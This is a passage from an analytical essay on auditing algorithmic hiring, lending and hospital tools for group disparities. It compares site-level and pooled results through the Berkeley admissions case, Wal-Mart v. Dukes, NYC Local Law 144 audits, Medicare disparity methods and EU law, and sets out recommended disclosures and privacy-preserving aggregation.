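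These restrictions do not prevent all selective grouping. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, describe a system that gives a favourable decision to half of women, half of men, half of lighter-skinned people and half of darker-skinned people, yet disadvantages darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Finer categories would reveal this, but the number of categories grows exponentially with the number of traits, leaving fewer people in each. Dividing data by site can also leave too little to test. At Berkeley, Bickel and colleagues had to leave 16 of the 101 departments out of most of their tests because those departments had no female applicants or rejected nobody.

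### Holding someone to the total

The argument from control can also favour the pooled result. When one vendor's model makes the decisions at every site, the vendor may be responsible for the differences between sites. The two banks described earlier each approved creditworthy women and men at equal rates, but the second bank's rate was much lower. If both banks use a model that works badly for the second bank's customers, each can truthfully report parity, even though the vendor has caused an 18-point gap between creditworthy women and men that appears only in the pooled figure.

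The vendor might object that each bank sets its own cut-off. If so, the banks control the difference in rates, and the vendor is responsible only for the score. An auditor can check whether the cut-offs or the scores caused the difference by applying one cut-off to the scores from both banks. The difference came from the cut-offs if the approval rates of creditworthy applicants then become equal, and from the scores if those rates remain far apart.

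A different argument, which favours judging the pool, considers the people affected. If most men use a more generous bank, it does not help a woman turned down for a loan that men at her own bank fared just as badly. Her prospects, and those of women as a group, depend on the banks they can reach. However, the pool in an audit may only reflect which organisations happened to sign up. A patient in Ohio does not choose among hospitals in Texas, so a pooled rate for both states describes nobody's prospects. Chandra and colleagues found large differences between hospital markets in the 1990s. Such differences matter to a national health agency, but an auditor interested in patients' choices should pool the hospitals within each market.

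The sorting may also be unjust. If schools discouraged girls from mathematics, an audit that compares only applicants to the same department treats the result of that discouragement as given. Defenders of site results point out that a university cannot undo twelve years of schooling in an admissions round, which is a good reason not to punish an admissions committee for the pooled gap. The gap still belongs in the audit because Berkeley could persuade schools to prepare girls and boys equally, as Bickel and colleagues proposed, and could create more places in crowded fields.

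### Who controls the rates, and who controls the sorting?

Much of this disagreement concerns the composition part, which depends on two factors: the difference in where the groups go and the difference between the sites' rates. Removing either one removes the composition part, so an auditor can ask who controls each of them:

| Case | Who controls the difference in site rates? | Who controls which people reach which site? | Who could close the gap? |
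|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, 1973 | The university and its departments | Mostly applicants, after years of schooling | The university in part; schools in part |
| Employer that assigns applicants to branches | Branch managers, under the employer | The employer | The employer |
| Shared model that works badly at some banks | The vendor | Mostly customers | The vendor |
| Independent hospitals with one ambulance service | Each hospital | The ambulance service, for emergencies | The ambulance service, within limits of distance |

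A body that controls neither factor should answer only for the gap at its own site. The employer in the second row controls both, so it should be judged on the pooled gap, even if rates are equal at each branch. The vendor controls only the rates, but it is still responsible for the pooled gap unless there is a good reason for rates to differ between hospitals, such as sicker patients at some of them.

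An organisation often has only partial control over whom it serves. A bank does not choose its customers, but it influences who they are by deciding where to open branches and whom to advertise to. One way to judge such cases is to ask whether the bank could shrink the composition part of the gap by changing its own policies, and what that would cost. Sometimes no organisation could do much, and then the pooled gap is a matter for governments. In either case, each site remains responsible for the gap within it. A hospital that refers women less often than equally ill men should still have to explain the difference, even if another hospital's opposite bias cancels it in the pool.

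### Store and region in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*

US courts have also argued over the level of comparison. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, female employees said the company discriminated by leaving pay and promotion to local managers, whose decisions favoured men. About 1.5 million women wanted to sue as one class, which required a question common to all their claims. Their expert compared women and men region by region and found significant gaps. Wal-Mart's expert compared them at or below store level and found no significant pay gap at about nine in ten stores.

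SCOTUSblog's *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* records that the Supreme Court ruled against the class five to four on 20 June 2011. The Court decided only whether the women could sue together, not whether Wal-Mart had discriminated. According to National Law Review's *US Supreme Court Rejects Gender Discrimination Class Action Against Wal-Mart*, the majority held that regional and national figures could not establish discrimination at store level, because a few stores could account for a whole region's gap. The National Women's Law Center (2012) criticised the majority for overriding the lower courts' view of this evidence.

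The majority's arithmetic is correct, since a regional gap of two points could come from a two-point gap at every store or a 20-point gap at a tenth of them. But the store-level figures were weak evidence too. As the 20 employers with an 8-point gap showed, most small sites can lack a significant gap even when all of them disadvantage women equally. The spread of the store gaps, with their margins of error, would have been more informative than a regional average or a count of significant stores. The plaintiffs later proposed smaller classes for three regions, but in 2013 a federal court in California refused to certify those too.

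A shared model might have led to a different result. The majority said that a biased testing procedure used across a company could supply the common question, but that Wal-Mart had no such procedure. A screening model that scores every applicant at every store is much closer to a test than to the discretion of thousands of managers. In May 2025, a federal court in California preliminarily allowed a nationwide age-discrimination claim to go forward collectively in *Mobley v. Workday*. The applicants had applied to many employers, but all challenged the same vendor's screening tools. That claim falls under a different statute with a more lenient early-stage standard, so the ruling does not show that a class like the one in *Dukes* would succeed.

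Two other rules limit what site-level and pooled results can prove. Title VII lets an employer offer different pay and conditions at different locations, provided it does not intend to discriminate, so a pooled pay gap that comes only from location is hard to challenge without evidence of intent. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not excuse a test that screens out one group at an earlier stage. The case involved successive stages of one promotion process, but its reasoning also weakens an employer's argument that pooled parity excuses a biased branch.

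### US enforcement in late 2026

Title VII's text has included *disparate impact*, the doctrine that makes unintended disparities unlawful, since 1991. An employer can defend a practice that causes such a disparity by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its staff to close pending charges based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding.

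None of these steps repealed the statute, and neither would the commission's planned withdrawal of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Workers can still bring their own suits, and states such as New Jersey apply the doctrine under their own laws. But the retreat of federal agencies makes *Dukes* more important. The commission can sue over a pattern across many sites without meeting class-action requirements, while private plaintiffs suing as a class have to show what the sites have in common.

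### Conditional demographic disparity and EU law

EU law also prohibits neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can justify them. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) proposes *conditional demographic disparity* as a standard statistic for the first step of such cases. The unconditional version compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted. At Berkeley, women were 37.5% of those rejected and 28.6% of those admitted, a disparity of about nine percentage points. The conditional version makes the same comparison among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as having applied to the same department.

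Bickel and colleagues illustrate the difference with two invented departments. "Machismatics" admits 200 of 400 men and 100 of 200 women, and "social warfare" admits 50 of 150 men and 150 of 450 women. Women are a third of both the admitted and the rejected in the first department, and three-quarters of both in the second, so there is no disparity within each department. But across both departments, women are 50% of those admitted and 57% of those rejected.

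Within a site, the measure is zero exactly when the two groups have equal selection rates, so it detects the same inequality as a site gap. It is useful to a court because whoever applies it must choose what to condition on, and the court can see that choice. It does not determine which conditions are legitimate. Conditioning on department would clear the invented university, just as conditioning on job grade could clear the employer that promoted mostly men. Wachter and colleagues think such choices require legal judgement, which a formula cannot replace. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, recommends "bias transforming" measures, which do not take existing inequality as a neutral starting point, because EU law aims at equality in practice. Auditors who condition on site should therefore have to explain why the sorting into sites is acceptable.

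EU equal-pay law has a test of responsibility that is close to the question of control. In *Lawrence* (2002), women who cleaned schools or prepared school meals for private contractors compared their pay with that of people employed by the local council. The Court of Justice rejected the comparison because the difference in pay did not come from a single source, so no one body was responsible for it or could correct it. By that reasoning, a company that sets pay for all its branches can face a comparison across them, while separate employers usually cannot. A vendor whose model serves separate employers doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it may be the single source of a disparity without employing any of the people its model scores.

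## What existing audit rules make public

Deciding who is responsible for a gap requires figures for each site and for the pool, but outsiders see only what auditors publish. New York City requires employers to post audits of their hiring tools online, but lets auditors base them on combined data from several employers. Medicare calculates results for each hospital but shows them only to that hospital.

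### The New York City summary

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an automated hiring or promotion tool in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* lists what the employer must post on its website: the date of the audit, the date the employer began using the tool, the source of the data, and the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. The employer must also post the number of applicants, their rate and their impact ratio for each sex, each ethnic category and each combination of the two.

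The rate is the selection rate for tools that select or classify people and the *scoring rate* for tools that score them. The scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The law sets no minimum for the impact ratio. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's Q&A *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require employers to act on the results, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

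The scoring rate can be misleading even for a single employer, because few employers use the median as their cut-off. If 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above the median, the impact ratio is 100%. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, women's interview rate is a third of men's. When the sample covers several employers, the median is pooled, so differences in scores between employers also affect the ratio. In the earlier example, these differences created an 80-point gap.

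### Merging employers' data

An employer can rely on an audit of several employers' data if it contributed data from its own use of the tool or has never used the tool. One audit can combine data from different types of jobs, such as warehouse workers and financial analysts.

The rule also sets no minimum on the data an employer contributes to a combined audit. Suppose an employer selects 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, an impact ratio of 50%. It joins a combined audit in which the other employers select 4,455 of 9,900 women and 4,455 of 9,900 men. The published ratio is above 99%. In one of the rule's examples, an employer with three years of statistically significant data, enough for a separate audit, may still choose the combined one. An employer whose own figures look bad has an obvious reason to choose it.

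The rule illustrates the calculation with data that a vendor collected from several employers. The sample table has one row for men (1,390 applicants, 667 selected) and one for women (1,181 applicants, 555 selected), with an impact ratio of 98%. Here is one way two employers could have produced those totals:

| Employer | Men applying | Men selected | Women applying | Women selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
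| A | 700 | 420 (60%) | 600 | 180 (30%) |
| B | 690 | 247 (36%) | 581 | 375 (65%) |
| Both | 1,390 | 667 (48%) | 1,181 | 555 (47%) |

Only the last row would be public. Both employers fail the four-fifths test badly, one because it selects too few women and the other because it selects too few men. The same last row could come from two employers with almost no gap between the selection rates of women and men.

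A reader can therefore calculate the pooled gap from the summary, but not the site gaps, the dissimilarity index or the split into a within-site part and a composition part. With ten employers and seven ethnic categories, the full table would contain 140 counts (applicants and selections for each category at each employer), while the summary contains 14 totals. The rule requires the employer to explain the source of the data, but does not specifically require it to say how many employers contributed or how much of the data is its own.

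An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the rule's sample table, this would apply to the 41 Native American applicants out of 2,584. A reader can still work out their ratio (85%) if the auditor follows the rule, because the summary must give the category's size and selection rate. Merging employers' data makes the exclusion apply more often. A group that makes up 100 of one employer's 1,000 applicants falls below the threshold in a pool of 10,000 if the other employers have no applicants from that group.

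### The HireVue audit that Pfizer posted

DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023) shows how an auditor applied these rules to real data from several employers. HireVue's assessments place applicants in a top, middle or bottom tier for qualities such as adaptability, and Pfizer distinguishes the bottom tier from the other two. The data cover applicants across the United States in 2021 and 2022. For adaptability in internships and graduate jobs, the audit lists 7,161 men with a selection rate of 68% and 3,884 women with a rate of 65%. The impact ratio for women is 95%.

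The table looks like the city's sample, but DCI did not add up the selections across employers. It analysed each employer's use of the tool separately because it considered the jobs and applicants too different to merge. It then added up the numbers of applicants, averaged the selection rates and took the geometric mean of the impact ratios.

For the two-department college, such a table would show a selection rate of 50% for both groups beside totals of 100 women and 100 men. A reader would conclude that the college admitted 50 of each, when it admitted 26 women and 74 men.

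DCI doesn't say in its note on the method how it weighted the employers, but the published figures show that it did not weight them by number of applicants. On communication, the selection rate is 68% for 8,734 white men, 69% for 3,875 white women and 70% for all 12,806 white applicants. Even if the other 197 white applicants had all passed, the pooled rate would be at most 69.3%.

Averaging largely removes the composition part, so the impact ratio describes how women fare against men at the same employer, which may be what an applicant wants to know. But opposite gaps can still cancel. In the table of employers A and B, women's selection rate is 50% of men's at A and 180% at B, and the geometric mean is 95%. The audit's figure for women on adaptability is also 95%, so a reader cannot tell from it whether every employer was close to parity.

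DCI warns that readers cannot calculate the ratios from the rates in the table. On communication, Hispanic women have a selection rate of 70% and white women have a rate of 69%, yet Hispanic women's ratio to white women is 93%. This can happen when the averages for the two groups cover different sets of employers.

The published ratios also depend on the comparison group. The city's formula divides by the highest rate, but DCI wanted a comparison group with enough data across employers. On agreeableness, it compared every combination of sex and ethnicity with Black women, whose selection rate was 62%. Women of two or more races had a rate of 58% and a published ratio of 87%. Asian women had the highest rate, 76%, and dividing 58% by that rate would give a ratio of about 76%, below the four-fifths threshold.

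DCI also left a group out of an employer's results if it made up less than 2% of applicants there, or had fewer than three people above or below the cut-off. On adaptability, the audit's table by ethnicity includes 300 applicants of two or more races, but its table by ethnicity and sex includes only 162. The audit lists no Native American applicants among more than 10,000 people. There may have been too few at every employer to analyse, in which case the audit omits their number and selection rate as well as their ratio.

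DCI must have had most of the site-by-group table, because it calculated results for each employer before averaging them. Its description of the method doesn't give the number of employers or Pfizer's share of the applicants.

### What other employers published

The Pfizer audit is one of 116 that Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected for *Auditing the Audits* between July 2023 and November 2024. The audits came from 44 reports, and each covers one tool and one type of position. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data from real applicants, and 16% used test data, which auditors had in some cases generated at random. The data source for the rest was unclear.

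Several employers appeared to have posted the same results. Gerchick and colleagues think reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably drew on the same analyses of HireVue tools. The rule allows this, but a job seeker who compared the four companies might mistake one set of results for four. All the duplicates were in audits by DCI, and the researchers could not explain all of them.

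In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 80%. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by ethnicity, or by ethnicity and sex together. An audit with many small categories will often produce a low ratio by chance, so the 53% figure does not mean that half the tools were discriminatory. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not tell which job the employer used the tool for.

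Another problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. To find out how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If a group has $n$ known applicants, $s$ of them selected, and there are $x$ unknown applicants, its selection rate must lie between

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

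The city's sample table mentions 250 applicants whose demographic group is unknown. Depending on their groups and outcomes, women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 81% to 117% if men's rate stays the same. For the 41 Native American applicants, the range is 12% to 178%. In the real audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 80%. That is an extreme case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they had the same ethnic mix as the other applicants, the figure would fall to 28%.

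Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors explain in detail how they collected, filtered and combined data from different employers. They also want results at cut-offs across the whole range of scores and suggest that audits document the cut-offs employers use. This information would help a reader judge whether a combined audit resembles what happens at any one employer. But a description of how an auditor merged the data cannot replace the separate counts.

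### A hiring tool examined position by position

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues show how much a combined audit can miss in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). They obtained about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by the vendor pymetrics, which assesses applicants with online games. Overall, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 90%, so a summary with one row per group would pass the four-fifths test.

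The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's ratio was below 80% and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. By this standard, 10.6% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% had it on Asian applicants. Some of these positions were popular, so the positions with adverse impact received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people.

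The true figures could be higher or lower. About 60% of applicants gave no ethnicity, and the study left out positions where fewer than 30 did. Comparing each group with the group that did best at a position also makes large gaps more likely by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the same test found adverse impact on white applicants at only 0.5% of positions.

Interviewed by Dunham (2026) for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, co-author Sarah Bana compared the pattern to a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disadvantages it for finance jobs, so that the averages look balanced. Such cancellation may explain part of the result. But Black applicants also trail in the pool, and few positions had adverse impact on white applicants, so the published figures also fit a simpler explanation, that small gaps at many positions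 dilute large gaps at others.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position, in line with US employment guidelines. They note that the city's guidance does not address the difference between combined and position-level ratios, and that its sample calculation, which pools data from several employers, may conflict with their recommendation.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

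In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Three-quarters of the test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the responsible department.

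The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of DCI, the firm that audited HireVue. The city agreed to review bias audits more thoroughly but declined to create a process for finding violations that no one has complained about.

The department has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and an early focus on areas including algorithmic decisions. Cunningham and Witt (2026) still listed Local Law 144 among employers' current obligations in August 2026. Stricter enforcement could mean fewer missing or careless audits, but a combined audit that follows the published rule perfectly would still have one row per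 group.

### Medicare's two results for each hospital

Medicare's *disparity methods* begin with the individual hospital. Quality Reporting Center's *PCHQR Program* (2024), a set of training slides, explains how they apply to unplanned readmissions within 30 days at 11 specialist cancer hospitals. The disadvantaged group is *dual-eligible* patients. These patients have Medicare and also qualify either for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, or for related help with Medicare's costs. Medicare first divided readmissions this way in the reports it sent these hospitals in July 2024.

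The *within-facility method* compares dual-eligible patients with other patients at the same hospital. In the slides' example, hospital A readmits 2 of its 5 dual-eligible patients (40%) and 2 of its 7 other patients (28.6%), a difference of 11.4 percentage points. The *across-facility method* compares a hospital's dual-eligible patients with the national average for dual-eligible patients, which in the example is the average over 11 hospitals. The real calculations also adjust for how ill the patients are.

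Each result puts the hospital in one of three categories. Within a hospital, outcomes count as similar if the two groups' rates differ by no more than one point, and otherwise as better or worse for dual-eligible patients. The across-facility method uses the same one-point band around the national average.

A hospital needs at least 25 dual-eligible patients to receive an across-facility category. For the within-facility category, the slides give the minimum as 12 dual-eligible patients, 12 other patients, "or" 25 patients in total, although a comparison needs both groups. These minimums are small for such narrow bands. With 12 patients in a group, one more readmission raises the unadjusted rate by more than eight percentage points, so a category alone is weak evidence of a difference.

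Using both methods reveals more than using either alone. If the college's departments were hospitals and admissions were referrals, both hospitals would have a gap of zero under the within-facility method. But hospital A would refer 20% of its women, six points below the 26% average for women across both hospitals, and hospital B's rate for women would be far above that average. Hospital A would learn that its referral rate for women is low, even though it refers men at the same rate.

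Neither method compares the two groups across all hospitals, so using both still leaves out the pooled gap. If 90% of the men in this example went to A instead of 10%, their pooled rate would fall from 74% to 26%, and the 48-point gap would disappear. Both hospitals would still receive the same two results, because neither result depends on how many men a hospital treats.

The slides' own numbers show the omission on a small scale. Hospital B readmits 2 of its 4 dual-eligible patients and 3 of its 8 other patients. The table gives the unadjusted figures:

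| Hospital | Dual-eligible patients readmitted | Other patients readmitted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 7 (28.6%) | 11.4 points |
| B | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 12.5 points |
| Both | 4 of 9 (44.4%) | 5 of 15 (33.3%) | 11.1 points |

The pooled gap is smaller than the gap at either hospital, which makes this a mild amalgamation paradox in Good and Mittal's sense. Kitagawa's formula splits the pooled gap into a within-site part of 12.0 points and a composition part of −0.8 points. The composition part is negative because dual-eligible patients are slightly more likely to be at A, the hospital with fewer readmissions. Medicare could calculate this split from the records it already has, but neither method includes it.

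As of November 2024, Medicare did not publish the disparity results or use them to set payments. Patients choosing a hospital and researchers who wanted to combine the results could not see them.

### Prediction-model guidelines and the EU's AI Act

TRIPOD-Cluster, a 2023 reporting checklist for medical researchers, covers prediction models developed or tested on clustered data, such as patients from different hospitals. Researchers who follow it describe the clusters and report how the model's performance varies between them, which would reveal a model that works well at one hospital and badly at another. But the checklist is mainly about differences between clusters, so a study could report accuracy at each hospital without giving separate figures for women and men there.

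Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to tell the organisations that use it, where appropriate, how it performs for specific groups of people. Annex IV requires technical documentation that includes test reports and the metrics the provider used to check for discriminatory effects. Regulators can request this documentation, but the provider does not have to publish it. Neither provision requires separate results for each organisation that uses the system, so a provider could report one figure per group, pooled across all its customers.

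## What an audit report should disclose

An auditor can show both the site results and the pooled result on a single page. Suppose three employers use the same screening tool:

| Employer | Women applying | Women selected | Men applying | Men selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 30 (30%) | 100% |
| B | 100 | 60 (60%) | 300 | 180 (60%) | 100% |
| C | 200 | 90 (45%) | 200 | 90 (45%) | 100% |
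| All | 700 | 270 (38.6%) | 600 | 300 (50.0%) | 77% |

Women trail by 11.4 points in the pool, although no employer has a gap. The within-site part is therefore zero, and the composition part is

$$(0.571-0.167)\times 0.30 + (0.143-0.500)\times 0.60 + (0.286-0.333)\times 0.45 = -0.114$$

which is the whole gap. The dissimilarity index is 0.405 and the employers' rates span 30 points, so under site parity the pooled gap could be at most 12.1 points. The actual gap is close to that limit because the groups differ mainly in how often they applied to A, the strictest employer, and B, the most lenient.

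### What different readers would conclude

Someone who saw only each employer's results would conclude that the tool selects women and men at the same rate, and would have no reason to ask why most of the women applied to the strictest employer.

Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that the tool fails the four-fifths test and might ask the vendor to correct it. If the vendor raised women's selection rates by the same proportion at every employer until the pooled rates matched, women's rates would rise to 39% at A, 78% at B and 58% at C. Men's impact ratio would then be 77% at all three, so the tool would pass in the pool but fail at every employer.

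A reader with both sets of figures would see that this correction is a mistake. The useful questions are why site A selects applicants at half site B's rate, and why so many women apply to A. Its rate may be lower because it has fewer vacancies or a higher cut-off, and more women may apply because it advertises in different places. Who is responsible for the gap depends on the answers, as it did at Berkeley.

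### Ten items and the errors they prevent

No published standard covers everything a reader of such an audit needs, but several cover parts of it. The most detailed is TRIPOD-Cluster, the checklist for medical prediction models. In *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) ask researchers to report performance with uncertainty intervals, both overall and for each cluster. They also ask for the size of each data source, the number of outcomes, the amount of missing data and the steps taken to make sources comparable. Gerchick and colleagues add recommendations from hiring audits, and Pfohl and colleagues recommend stating the causal assumptions behind a comparison between groups.

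In the table, "published" means that at least one of these three sources recommends the item or something close to it. "Arithmetic" means that none of them does, but the calculations show why a reader needs the item.

| What to disclose | Error it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each site and for the pool | Taking parity at one level as proof of parity at the other | Published |
| Numbers of people and selections, by site and group | Relying on averaged rates that nobody can check | Published for sites; arithmetic for groups within sites |
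| Within-site and composition parts, with the weights used | Blaming sites for a gap that comes from who applied where, or the reverse | Arithmetic |
| Range of site rates and dissimilarity index | Assuming that site parity keeps the pooled gap small | Arithmetic |
| Definition of a site, and the result under another reasonable division | Missing a gap that the grouping hides | Published in part; arithmetic |
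| Cut-offs, and whether scores mean the same at every site | Mistaking a difference in scales for a difference between people | Published |
| Missing, suppressed and noisy data | Mistaking an artefact of the data for a gap or for parity | Published |
| Confidence intervals and a test of whether site gaps differ | Treating a small sample as proof of parity | Published |
| Share of the pool that comes from the organisation relying on the audit | Attributing other organisations' results to it | Published in part; arithmetic |
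| The question that the headline figure answers | Reading a pooled gap as unequal treatment within sites | Published |

Reporting at two levels also has a legal precedent. National Law Review reports that the EU's pay transparency directive will require employers with 150 or more staff to report the gender pay gap both across the company and within each category of workers who do the same or equally valuable work. The European Parliament lists the first deadline for employers with at least 250 staff as 7 June 2027. National laws are late, though, and in September 2026 Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* reported that 22 EU countries had not fully adopted the rules. The directive's categories are jobs within one company, so it is a precedent for reporting at two levels but not for comparing organisations.

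An audit report should disclose the counts, the range of selection rates and the dissimilarity index. If a report gave only the three employers' selection rates, the pooled gap could be up to 30 points in either direction. Adding the dissimilarity index lowers that limit to 12.1 points, and the counts give the exact gap. The range and the index also help a reader judge what would reduce the gap. For example, if the same people applied but A selected 40% and B selected 50%, the pooled gap would fall to 3.8 points.

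An audit report should disclose how it defines a site, because the definition affects how much of the pooled gap the audit attributes to composition. Suppose A and C are branches of one company, and the auditor counts them as a single site. That site selects 210 of 600 women (35%) and 120 of 300 men (40%), a five-point gap that neither branch has. The pooled gap is still 11.4 points, but the audit now attributes 3.4 points to gaps within sites and 8.0 to composition.

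A finer division can also reveal gaps. C might have two offices, one selecting 60 of 150 women (40%) and 10 of 50 men (20%), and the other selecting 30 of 50 women (60%) and 80 of 150 men (53%). Both offices select men at a lower rate than women, although C as a whole selects 45% of each group. Auditors cannot publish every possible division, but they should explain the one they chose and try at least the obvious alternatives, such as company, branch and job. Choosing the divisions before seeing the results makes it harder to pick a flattering one.

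**Missing data.** The effect of missing data depends on where the people of unknown sex applied. Suppose A had another 100 applicants of unknown sex and selected 30 of them. If all were men, women's pooled impact ratio would rise from 77% to 82% and pass the four-fifths test. If all were women, it would fall to 75%. Reporting only a total for the whole audit would hide that all 100 applied to the strictest employer. Gerchick and colleagues recommend giving selection rates for people of unknown sex or ethnicity, which helps narrow the possible results.

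An audit report should also disclose any privacy noise and how much it could shift the pooled gap. In the protocol that Ali and colleagues propose, each site adds noise to its four counts before encrypting them. With their setting of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the noise would typically shift the three employers' pooled gap by about 0.8 points.

An audit report should disclose confidence intervals for the gaps it measures. The observed gap is zero at every employer, but the 95% intervals extend about 10 points either side of zero at A and C and 11 at B. Taking the site shares as fixed, the interval is six points either side of zero for the within-site part and 9 to 14 points for the composition part. The auditor can be confident that composition produced most of the observed gap, but could not certify parity within employers to a five-point tolerance, even on average. Certifying the average to that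 tolerance would take about 1,850 people with the same mix of applicants, instead of 1,300.

The Breslow–Day test finds no difference between the employers, but with samples of this size, that is weak evidence that they are alike. The report should therefore also give the spread of the gaps across sites.

**A report should disclose the organisation's own share of the data.** Employer A supplied 500 of the 1,300 applicants, or 38%. A fourth employer could rely on the same audit without supplying any data, and the pooled result would then describe none of its applicants. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit it had posted. A report can also show how much one organisation affects the result. Without employer A, women's pooled impact ratio would be 93%.

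The Boston Women's Workforce Council calculates two pay gaps. According to Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024), in *PETs in Practice*, the raw gap compares all women's pay with all men's, while the adjusted gap compares people in the same position and allows for experience and education. The raw gap reflects where women are in the job hierarchy, and the adjusted gap is closer to a measure of equal pay for equal work. The size of the gap also depends on how pay is defined. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) gives a 2025 gap of 12 cents on the dollar, or 18 cents when performance pay and other cash compensation are included. A reader who sees only "the pay gap" in a headline cannot tell which of these is meant.

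### Why sites may refuse to publish their counts

The counts show how many people apply to an employer and how selective it is, which a competitor might want to know. An employer may also fear a lawsuit. The Boston project stalled at first because companies worried about the legal and commercial risks of sharing payroll data, and the third parties that might have held the data also feared lawsuits.

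Publishing only totals does not always keep each employer's figures private. If A and B were the only two employers, the published totals would be 180 of 500 women and 210 of 400 men. A could subtract its own 120 of 400 women and 30 of 100 men, leaving 60 of 100 women and 180 of 300 men, which is B's entire row. B could recover A's row in the same way. Secure aggregation would not prevent this, because it protects the figures only while the totals are being computed.

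Statistical agencies face this problem when they publish tables about businesses. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a handbook on protecting such tables, describes the usual minimum of three contributors to any published total. With three employers, A learns only the sum of B's and C's counts. But three may not be enough if two employers share an adviser who knows both their figures, or if one is much larger than the others.

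For the second case, the chapter recommends testing whether the second-largest contributor could subtract its own figure from the total and estimate the largest contributor's too closely. If so, the total is unsafe. In the example, the employers selected 300 men, 90 of them at C. C therefore knows that A and B selected 210 between them. If C used 210 as its estimate for B, it would overestimate B's actual figure of 180 by 17%. The total would pass if the test required an error of at least 10%, but fail if it required 20%.

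Even if a total doesn't reveal any one site's counts, publishing other figures alongside it can. If the report gave the pooled impact ratio with and without A, along with the totals behind each, anyone could subtract to get A's counts. If A and C published their own results, anyone could use the totals to work out B's, even if B had refused to publish them.

### Giving different readers different amounts of detail

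A graded scheme can limit this exposure without leaving the public with only a pooled figure:

| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Regulator | The full table by site and group, cut-offs, site definitions and missing data |
| Each site | Its own row and the public figures |
| Public | Pooled counts and rates, both parts of the gap, the dissimilarity index, the number of sites outside the tolerance, intervals, and a description of the data and its limits |

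The regulator can recalculate everything and investigate individual sites. The public can see whether a gap arises mainly within sites or from composition, without learning which site has which rate. Each site can also see how it compares with the rest, as in Boston, where participating companies privately receive their rank.

Massachusetts has adopted a simpler version for pay. According to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*, employers with at least 100 employees must submit wage data to the state, which publishes only aggregate figures. Medicare's disparity reports have no public tier.

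Under the scheme, only the regulator sees the exact range of site rates, because that range can reveal a lot when there are few sites. Suppose the public report included the range, 30% to 60%, and the fact that all three employers had parity. A, whose rate is 30%, would know that another employer selected 60% of its applicants. A could combine this with the totals to deduce that this employer had at most 200 female applicants and exactly 200 more men than women. With 50 employers, the same range would reveal very little.

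A site can learn about the others even from the recommended public figures. A's share of the women exceeds its share of the men by 0.405, which equals the entire dissimilarity index, so A learns that neither of the other employers has a larger share of the women than of the men. Before publishing, the auditor should check what each site could work out from the public figures and its own row. If there are only two sites, they must either accept that each will learn the other's counts or let only the regulator see the exact totals. Rounding the public figures helps, but may not help much with two sites.

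This scheme disadvantages applicants. A woman deciding where to apply would benefit from knowing that A selects 30% and B selects 60%, but she cannot learn this from the public version. If a regulator decided that applicants' interest outweighed commercial secrecy, it could require named results for large employers, whose counts reveal nothing about individuals.

### Calculating the parts without a full table

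Sites that will not give their counts even to a regulator can still produce the public figures through the two-round secure aggregation described earlier. The aggregation gives the pooled totals, the within-site part of the pooled gap and the number of sites outside the tolerance. The server subtracts the within-site part from that gap to get the composition part.

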